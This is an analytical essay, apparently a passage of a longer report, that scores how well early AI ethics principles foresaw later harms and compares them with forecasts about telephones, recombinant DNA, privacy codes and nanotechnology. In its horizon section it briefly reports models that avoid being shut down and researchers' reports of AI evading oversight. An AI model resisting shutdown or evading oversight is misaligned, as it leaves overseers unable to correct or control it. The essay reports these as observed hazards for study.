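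OpenAI provides the fairest comparison, because the company wrote twice within a year. Its Charter of April 2018 named none of the eleven harms, while its post of February 2019 named four. The post's policy passage was only a few hundred words, so extra length can't explain the difference. By then the company had a particular model and had to decide whether to publish it, and that decision may have focused its attention on harms as much as the model did. The warnings may also have served as publicity, since saying that a product is too powerful to release advertises it.

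### Where the horizon lies

Lazar tries to separate this kind of foresight from guesswork with the idea of a technological horizon, which limits ethicists to plausible extensions of present systems and institutions. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that ethicists who let institutions vary too would have to invent a whole society before they could say how AI would affect it. He also argues that they can't influence the design of a purely hypothetical system, except by stopping AI research altogether.

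The GPT-2 post suggests that it is easier to foresee a product than what people will do with it. OpenAI listed writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents" among the likely benefits, which is a decent description of ChatGPT almost four years before its release. But the post doesn't mention that people might become attached to a dialogue agent.

Lazar suspects that even "transformative" AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, lies within the horizon. He expects it to resemble present systems at least as much as R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, resembles GPT-2. R1 and GPT-2 have similar architectures, but someone who had studied GPT-2 closely in 2019 would have had little reason to worry about models that avoid being shut down. Similar architecture may be enough to predict some of a later model's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence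 about the model's hazards.

The horizon works better as a check on overconfident predictions, such as the early ones that synthetic content would destroy democracy. The four texts mostly avoided such predictions. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that models might lower the cost of disinformation, and they reported the opposing view that hiring people would stay cheaper. Cautious claims like these held up through the 2024 elections, when people were overstating AI's effect, according to an analysis that Lazar cites.

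The idea offers no way to find the horizon in advance, and Lazar accepts that reasonable experts disagree about where it is. Brundage and colleagues looked too far ahead for the five-year horizon they set. They included a scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister, as well as automated hacking, which did not become common until 2026. Weidinger and colleagues did not look far enough ahead. They set their horizon at "several step changes" beyond the best systems of the day and so excluded evasion of oversight, which researchers were reporting within five years. In hindsight, any harm that arrived will seem to have been within the horizon, so the idea can be tested only when writers commit to a boundary beforehand, as both groups did.

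## Warnings without matching harms

A document that warned of everything would get a perfect coverage score, and correcting for chance only partly removes this advantage. The correction lowers a document's score for every category it names, but researchers mostly draw their categories from harms that have already happened. For example, a list of failures behind generative AI incidents has no category for robots becoming legal persons, so warning about that in 2018 does not lower a document's score, even if the worry was unfounded.

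A fair score must therefore also include precision, the share of a document's warnings that later events bore out. Only warnings with a foresight grade of at least 2 should count, because a document that warned only that "AI may cause harm" would otherwise score 100%. To calculate precision, coders have to rule on every unmatched warning, which is a problem the document named but for which the databases hold few or no incidents.

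### Four explanations for a missing harm

Mengesha and colleagues treat an incident count as the product of use, harm per use and the share of harm recorded. If the count is close to zero, at least one of the three must be very small. Harm per use can be small for two reasons, so there are four possible explanations for a count near zero.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
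| Mistaken: the technology rarely does this harm | Wide use, good records and little harm, even where nobody took precautions | Counts as a false alarm |
| Premature: few people use the technology that way yet | Low usage figures, then harm that grows with use | Left out until a date fixed in advance |
| Prevented: people acted on the hazard in time | Less harm where people took precautions than where they didn't | Counts as a hit |
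| Unrecorded: the harm happens out of sight | Surveys, audits or court documents that reveal cases | Left out until somebody measures the harm |

None of the four changes the foresight grade, which rates only what the drafters wrote.

How a coder explains the unmatched warnings can easily decide a document's score. Suppose a document makes ten warnings and incidents match six of them. If the other four were mistaken, its precision is 60%. If people prevented all four harms, it is 100%. If the four include one warning of each kind, two are excluded from the count and precision is seven out of eight, or 88%. A sympathetic coder could therefore add 40 percentage points without finding any new incidents, so anyone who claims credit for prevention should have to produce the comparison. The label "premature" is almost as easy to abuse, because a defender of the warning can always say that the harm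 is still to come.

### Crash dilemmas for driverless cars

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people expected driverless cars to face such choices. Goodall (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, a preprint of a 2014 paper, argued more carefully that automated cars will almost certainly crash sometimes, even when every part works. Unlike a train, a car can compare several paths and pick the least harmful one, and some of those decisions will have a moral component that nobody knows how to put into software.

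The general AI guidelines mostly ignored the subject, as Hagendorff noted, but a German government commission addressed it in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The report included a rule that a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by features such as age or gender, according to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre.

Investigators of real crashes have found other problems. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes no choice between victims. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to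 the human operator, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

Larger collections of crashes look even less like the trolley problem. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied 736 American crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved cars able to drive themselves without a human ready to take over. In 429 of them the automated car was standing still. The researchers judged it the main contributor in 52 cases and possibly so in another 25. Nobody died. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to sort 970 Californian reports, many of them probably about the same crashes. In the largest group, 27%, somebody hit a stopped car from behind.

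Neither team had a category for dilemmas, however, and one would have been hard to use because a coder has to know where else the car could have gone. Alam and colleagues found that the automated car's speed and lane were each missing from 76% of reports. One of the cases closer to a dilemma comes from Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which describes a car in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and was then hit from behind by another vehicle.

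The absence of deaths is also weaker evidence than it seems. Waymo, which had the most driverless traffic in the study, covered about 50 million miles without a driver. On Teoh and colleagues' figures, human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so they would have had only about one in 50 million miles. If one fatal crash in a thousand involved a real choice of victims, human drivers would face such a choice about once every 45 billion miles.

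Goodall was never concerned only with these rare cases. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), he suspects that the press uses the trolley problem to stand for many subtler decisions with uncertain and often minor consequences. Critics can then easily attack the trolley problem and dismiss the subtler decisions along with it. For example, a car might leave slightly less room for cyclists than for lorries. No single crash would reveal this, but the software would repeat the imbalance on every trip until it showed up as extra crashes.

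That version can be tested with crash rates. Teoh and colleagues estimate that, per mile, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police than human drivers did. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this rests on just three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. That is too little evidence to conclude that the cars endanger cyclists, but a few hundred million more miles should settle the question.

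The popular version of the warning, that choosing victims would be the central moral problem of driverless cars, looks mistaken. The narrower claim that a deadly dilemma will happen someday is premature, and the subtler imbalance Goodall described has not been recorded so far. A coder who treats these three claims as one warning could justify almost any verdict on it.

### Legal personhood for robots

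Comparing a proposal with later incidents requires identifying the harm it was meant to address. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons", out of concern that people hurt by an independent machine might find nobody legally required to compensate them. Joanna Bryson, who had helped to write the British robot principles, and two legal scholars warned of nearly the opposite that year, arguing that companies could use such a status to shield themselves from liability.

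The harm the critics warned of has not happened, because no European government has created the status. The Parliament itself said in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its government from recognising AI as a legal person. This looks like prevention, since lawmakers considered the idea and rejected it. But nobody knows how often companies would have abused the status, because no country has tried it, so the warning should be left out of the precision score.

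The Parliament's own worry has held up only in part. In the Tempe case, the NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's distraction and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian and Arizona's lax oversight as contributing factors. It did not need to treat the car as a person, but it was investigating causes rather than legal liability. European lawmakers have dealt with part of the liability problem by revising existing law on defective products. The revised law explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

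### Mass unemployment

Eight of the 21 guidelines in Hagendorff's preprint discussed the future of employment, but his table doesn't show whether they forecast mass unemployment or, for example, recommended retraining people. Hagendorff himself wrote that companies could cause "massive job losses" with AI, citing a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, a period that ends in 2033 at the latest.

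Incident databases rarely record lost jobs, but governments survey employment every month, so mass unemployment could hardly go unrecorded. No government has done enough to protect jobs from AI to make prevention a plausible explanation either. The two remaining explanations are that the warnings of mass unemployment were mistaken or that they were premature.

Recent US productivity growth looks too slow for AI to be replacing workers on a large scale. If AI took over a tenth of all working hours and output stayed the same, output per remaining hour would rise by about 11%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Some displacement could still be occurring, because people who lose good jobs and take less productive ones lower the average. Particular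 groups could also be doing badly, such as young workers in occupations exposed to AI, among whom the Stanford economists found falling employment in 2025.

The evidence so far better supports the milder warning of growing inequality, which was favored in DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy. The *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of America's gross domestic income, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

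Coders should not score the strong forecast of mass unemployment until 2033 if the drafters relied on Frey and Osborne. If the drafters gave no period, coders have to choose one, and should do so before looking at the latest figures.

### Deception in elections

Lazar called it premature to predict that synthetic content would destroy democracy, citing *AI's Impact on Elections Is Being Overblown*, an analysis of the 2024 elections by Felix Simon and colleagues. At the end of 2024, many coders would have judged the warning mistaken.

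Campaigns had barely used AI-generated ads in 2024. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, $187 million was spent promoting such ads in that month's American midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The 2024 figure must have been below about $62,000, which is tiny for a presidential election year. Fake videos and robocalls also circulated in 2024 without paid promotion, so the ratio exaggerates the growth in AI content as a whole. Even so, the modest effects in 2024 are weak evidence of what happens when campaigns use the technology heavily.

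Spending on the ads isn't evidence that they deceived anybody. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the ads used AI for purposes ranging from replacing stock footage to creating deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had by then found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it. The lack of disclosure is harmless when the generated image is a wheat field, but voters may well believe that the Texas candidate's monologue is real.

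Campaigns have now done part of what people warned of. Brundage and colleagues wrote about faked video in political propaganda in 2018, and their warning about deception should count as correct, but a prediction that democracy would collapse would not, at least so far. Incident reports can't show whether the deceptive ads changed votes. That would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them.

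Few principle sets gain or lose much from this case, because hardly any besides the Montréal Declaration mentioned propaganda.

### Discriminatory decisions and the prevention argument

Lazar argues that early warnings limited the harm from discrimination. He thinks it would be wrong to infer from the modest damage that the fears were overblown, because researchers had shown that carelessly built systems would be biased in predictable ways and had argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

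Racial and gender discrimination, though, were common among the incidents that Wei and Zhou sorted. A passport checker in New Zealand rejected an Asian man's photograph because it judged his eyes to be closed, and hiring software passed fewer women than men. Google's warning about biased datasets and the OECD's clause on representative data therefore count as hits in a precision score. Counting them doesn't depend on the argument that a warning can lack matching incidents because it prevented the harm.

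Lazar's claim is about scale, which is much harder to check, and he gives no figure for the harm people feared or the harm that occurred. The incident counts don't support his claim either. Wei and Zhou's yearly total, which covers all kinds of issue, fell after 2016 but rose again to its highest level in 2020, when most of the warnings had already been published. A low count wouldn't prove much anyway, because either prevention or poor records could explain it.

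A better test would follow the warning to the people who were supposed to act on it.

#### What a code did to developers' choices

Critics of AI principles often cite an experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and they saw a short version with a link to the full text.

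All participants then considered 11 situations, many of them adapted from questions that programmers had asked online. In one, a developer could either copy the company's source code onto a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for either students or professionals.

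Hagendorff summarises this as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. McNamara and colleagues measured only what people said they would do. Their control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the study compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. The groups were also small, with 49 professionals in one and 56 in the other. A code would have had to shift an evenly split answer by about 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and by more after correcting for the number of tests. An effect half that size would matter a great deal to a company, and the study could easily have missed it.

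The study also found a more encouraging result in a situation resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software, while 12 of the other 44 had. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, and 42 agreed to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code of ethics. However, the study did not assign students to learn about the scandal, so those who knew of it may have been more careful to begin with.

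None of the experiment's 11 situations involved a biased algorithm, and the ACM's code covers computing in general, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the AI principles of 2018. It does cast doubt on the idea that principles prevent harm by changing the decisions of developers who read them.

#### Audits, tools and law

The researchers whom Lazar credits mostly studied technology that already existed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, and found that the programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested two companies not included in the first audit, Amazon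 and Kairos, whose programs misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

Showing that a warning prevented harm requires a comparison like this one, between companies that received a specific warning and companies that did not. It covers only five companies, and it measures error rates in a test rather than harms such as the loss of a job. But it fits Lazar's account much better than the ACM experiment does, because the audit's public results showed each warned company which product failed and by how much.

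Engineering tools also work by making a bias visible to someone who can fix it before release. Hagendorff lists several that technology companies offered by 2019, including the What-If Tool and Fairness Flow. He also praises a proposal by Gebru and colleagues for standard datasheets, which record a dataset's contents, purpose and method of collection. A developer who sees from the datasheet that a dataset contains mostly white faces can choose another one without having to interpret the word "fairness". The existence of such tools doesn't show how many developers use them.

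Laws can bind companies that would ignore both an audit and a toolkit. American employers were liable for discrimination in hiring long before they used AI, so they had a reason to test their software regardless of what ethicists wrote. This liability is a possible alternative explanation for any harm that stayed small. Principles may also have helped prevent harm through legislation, even if no engineer read them, since the European Union's AI Act refers to the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's experts.

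The newer laws have not yet produced much evidence. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a rule that employers who use automated hiring tools must have them independently audited for bias and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits at 391 employers in 2024 and found 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is influential enough to fall under the rule, so a company with no published audit may not have needed one, or may have broken the law.

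## Foresight about earlier technologies

The five general AI principle sets from outside Montréal could each have named eleven later harms, but together they made only nine of the 55 possible mentions. This low rate may be normal for early writing about a technology. For comparison, researchers have scored past predictions about telephones, rockets and computers, and some rules from the 1970s are now old enough to judge.

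### How often old predictions came true

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, collected 186 predictions about the telephone made over 65 years and asked which were good, which went wrong, and why. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, report his main conclusion that the best predictions came from the few people who considered the technology and its market together. Some journalists and reformers, for instance, expected the telephone to defeat crime, but telephone developers and police experts did not. According to Elon University, people also expected the telephone to strengthen democracy and let workers move out of the cities, and people later predicted nearly the same things about the internet.

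Other predictions correctly identified what people would want but named the wrong technology to provide it. Many of Alexander Graham Bell's contemporaries thought the telephone would bring concerts and news into the home. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a Hungarian telephone newspaper, founded in 1893, that eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later did the same job better. Pool wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", and found such cases hard to judge even a century later.

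Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, but didn't grade them because most were too vague to measure. A few people gave numbers. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, guessed 300 million by the end of the decade. The actual number in 2000 was around 400 million. Common predictions were that the internet would escape existing copyright law and would not protect privacy.

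Researchers who have graded technology predictions have usually found slightly fewer than half correct. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened. A textbook chapter, *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, summarises his figures for 18 technology areas. The median area had 45% right, and the range ran from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight experts rated 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. About 45% of these forecasts were judged correct. The correct ones were concentrated in computers and communication. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports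 that about 80% of the forecasts in that field were correct, because the trends of falling cost and rising capability were already visible in 1967 and continued.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a larger exercise from 2022. He wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb ignored their fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated how far it departed from conventional wisdom at the time. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

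The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The last column is the first column minus the second.

| Writer | All predictions correct | On what technology could do | On technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
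| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

All three writers were less accurate when their predictions involved people. Together they got 51% right on what technology could do and 35% on everything else. Wise found the same pattern in his much older sample, where predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This matters a good deal for AI principles, which are almost entirely about effects. Clarke was wrong more often than right about society, and a drafter who matched his accuracy would be too.

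Technology forecasts tend to be less accurate the further ahead they look. In an analysis for the US Department of Defense, Bryce Space and Technology found that past forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-term ones. Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999, which found that those for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, while those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

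### Who does the grading

The programmer Dan Luu thinks that futurists' record is far worse than this. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could score got more than 10% of their predictions right. He scored different people, which explains part of the disagreement, but much of it comes from how strictly he graded. An admirer of Kurzweil scored him at 86% on a list of predictions from Wikipedia, while Luu scored the same list at 7%.

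Arb's scores have the same weakness. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb's scorers first marked this as correct. When a reader objected, Arb changed the mark to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat the work on one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

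These forecasts have no good baseline. The textbook chapter calls Wise's 45% "much better than chance", but a prediction like "cheap worldwide communication" has no chance rate to compare against. Muehlhauser points out that a 1967 poll of experts would have shown which of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were obvious at the time, but no such poll exists. Safe predictions can also raise a score. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting on very conservative outcomes, and Heinlein got some of his credit for predicting that nobody would travel through time.

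The studies also disagree about expertise. Luu found that people with deep knowledge of a subject did best, but he picked them from memory because they had decent records. Wise, who didn't choose his forecasters that way, found that general technical expertise helped only weakly and specific expertise not at all. If Wise is right, it is less surprising that a declaration built on public workshops in Montréal did better than lists from two AI companies.

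The 45% figure is not comparable to the drafters' nine out of 55, because the forecast studies count how many predictions came true, while the grades for AI principles count how many harms a document had named. Arb did not check what Asimov had failed to mention about 2014, and he would presumably have done badly on that measure.

A closer comparison is with the ten risks that DeepMind's researchers anticipated in 2021 but had not yet observed. Under Arb's rule of dropping ambiguous cases, these predictions would score six out of six, but they were worded so cautiously that they were hard to get wrong.

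### Recombinant DNA

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where the Future of Life Institute held its AI conference in 2017. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and give people cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford had asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments until they could discuss them.

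The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For riskier work they also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss soon bred a strain that needed nutrients it could get only in a laboratory. They said a few experiments, such as copying the genes for potent toxins, should wait. As a warning about laboratory accidents, the guidelines score a 3 because they specify the organism, the escape route and the injury.

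The feared accidents did not happen. Berg wrote decades later that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This could mean that the warning was mistaken or that the precautions worked, but the later relaxation of the rules helps to tell which. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made rules based on the guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976, began to relax them at the end of 1978, and within a few years had exempted most experiments. If the precautions had been preventing serious harm, harm should have increased as they were lifted. None was documented, so the warning was probably a false alarm for ordinary experiments.

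That does not make the guidelines a failure, because the participants had agreed in advance that precautions should start strict and change as people learned more, and the NIH had a committee to make the changes. Collingridge would recommend a similar approach five years later.

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, which left the largest gaps in the guidelines. The Soviet Union was then building up a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

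About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, and the programme covered much of what the first meeting had left out, including weapons and organisms meant for use outside the laboratory. Reassessments of the 1975 meeting revived a criticism that Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues had made in 2015. They argued that the scientists had defined the problem as laboratory safety, which scientists could manage by themselves, and so kept the public out of the larger questions. That seems fair as a description, but a few days of argument about altering human beings would probably have produced no guidelines.

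Participants at the anniversary meeting also discussed mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life and which immune systems might fail to recognise. Because nobody has made one, anyone who writes rules for them now is closer to the position of the AI drafters of 2018 than to Berg's.

### Fair information practices

In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, under the computer scientist Willis Ware, proposed a code for computerised records about people. In brief:

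- Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what information a record holds about them and how the keeper uses it.
- People must be able to prevent a keeper from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct a record.
- Keepers must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and guard against misuse.

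Congress based the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies, on these practices. They remain central to the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines and the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. The Privacy Act and the OECD guidelines both predate the web, which opened to the public in 1991.

The third practice also fits foundation models well, as when a person posts details of an illness to get advice from a support group and a developer trains a model on the post. The code deserves a 3 on scraped personal data, though it was written 49 years before ChatGPT. Of the six general AI principle sets, only the Montréal Declaration got that grade. The committee had studied working record systems and described what a record keeper can do to a person. That has changed much less than computers have, so the code still applies even though the committee did not imagine the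 web or language models.

The code's remedies have held up less well than its account of the problem. Correcting a record in a trained model is as hard as revoking data from it, and consent had already become a weak protection on the web. The legal scholar Fred Cate argued in 2006 that lawmakers had reduced the practices to notices and choices that do little to protect anyone. The code's long life in law shows that its concepts were useful, but it is much weaker evidence that people have more privacy because of it.

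### Nanotechnology

Ethicists began studying nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, unusually early. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2000 and provided significant funding for work on ethical, legal and social implications, and Europe and Japan set up similar programmes. Some of the resulting literature discussed tiny machines that copy themselves, or technology that would stop people ageing. Nordmann argued that this work wasted ethical concern on imagined futures.

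Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever matters most, and that a ban on remote scenarios would rule out some of their most important projects. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, proposed a compromise in 2010. He thought far-off visions were worth exploring to clarify concepts and assumptions, but that nobody should treat the results as advice about present decisions.

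This history supports Nordmann's position fairly well. The hazard with the best evidence was an ordinary one that had nothing to do with self-copying machines. In 2008, researchers who injected long carbon nanotubes into mice found inflammation like that caused by asbestos. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended in 2004 that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, based partly on what toxicologists knew about existing dusts and fibres.

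His claim about waste is harder to support. Philosophers who stopped writing about immortality would not have tested nanotubes on mice instead. Much of the ethics programmes' funding also came from nanotechnology budgets, and might otherwise have paid for more chemistry.

Brey reviewed Moor's 2005 essay twenty years later and judged it largely correct. Moor had argued that ethicists needed to start earlier, work with scientists and improve their methods, and Brey thinks they have since done so. Moor's choice of technologies has a more mixed record. Gene editing revolutionized genetics, but nanotechnology and neurotechnology have been less transformative than people expected, despite significant advances. The digital revolution, which Moor had said was still under way, went on to produce smartphones, social media and modern AI.

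Getting one prediction in three right is ordinary for a forecaster, and it did little to weaken Moor's argument, because the advice to start early doesn't depend on which technology comes next. Brey's praise for the field needs more caution. He cites new methods (some of them his own), new funding, and the hiring of ethicists by companies and governments. This evidence shows that ethicists changed how they work, but not whether those changes reduced harm.

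### What the lasting rules have in common

The European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research in 2008. Its seven principles include sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness and accountability, and would fit in a list of AI principles written ten years later.

| | Fair information practices, 1973 | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | European nanotechnology code, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
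| Working technology to examine | Yes | Yes | For particles, but not for the imagined machines |
| Scope | Records about people | Laboratory accidents | All research at the nanoscale |
| Planned revision | No | Yes | Yes, every two years |
| Means of enforcement | A federal law within 18 months | Conditions on grants | Voluntary |
| Later influence | Still central to privacy law | A model for laboratory safety rules | Slight |

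Both lasting texts had a narrow scope and addressed a technology that already worked. It is less clear that a plan for revision helped them last. The biologists had a plan and used it, but the European code also had one and did not last. Ware's committee had no such plan, yet lawmakers in several countries revised the practices it proposed because they found them worth revising.

Enforcement could explain the pattern as well as scope can. The NIH could withhold a laboratory's money and Congress could pass a law, so the two American texts may have lasted because powerful institutions adopted them early, regardless of what their drafters foresaw. But a narrow rule about a working technology is also easier to enforce, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

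Three cases are too few to settle this. If each feature were equally likely to be present or absent in each case, one feature in eight would match all three outcomes by chance, so someone who considered 24 features could expect to find three that did. All three cases are also famous, and the two successes are famous because they lasted. A better test would start from every code that governments and professional bodies wrote for new technologies between, say, 1950 and 1990, including narrow, practical ones that are now forgotten.
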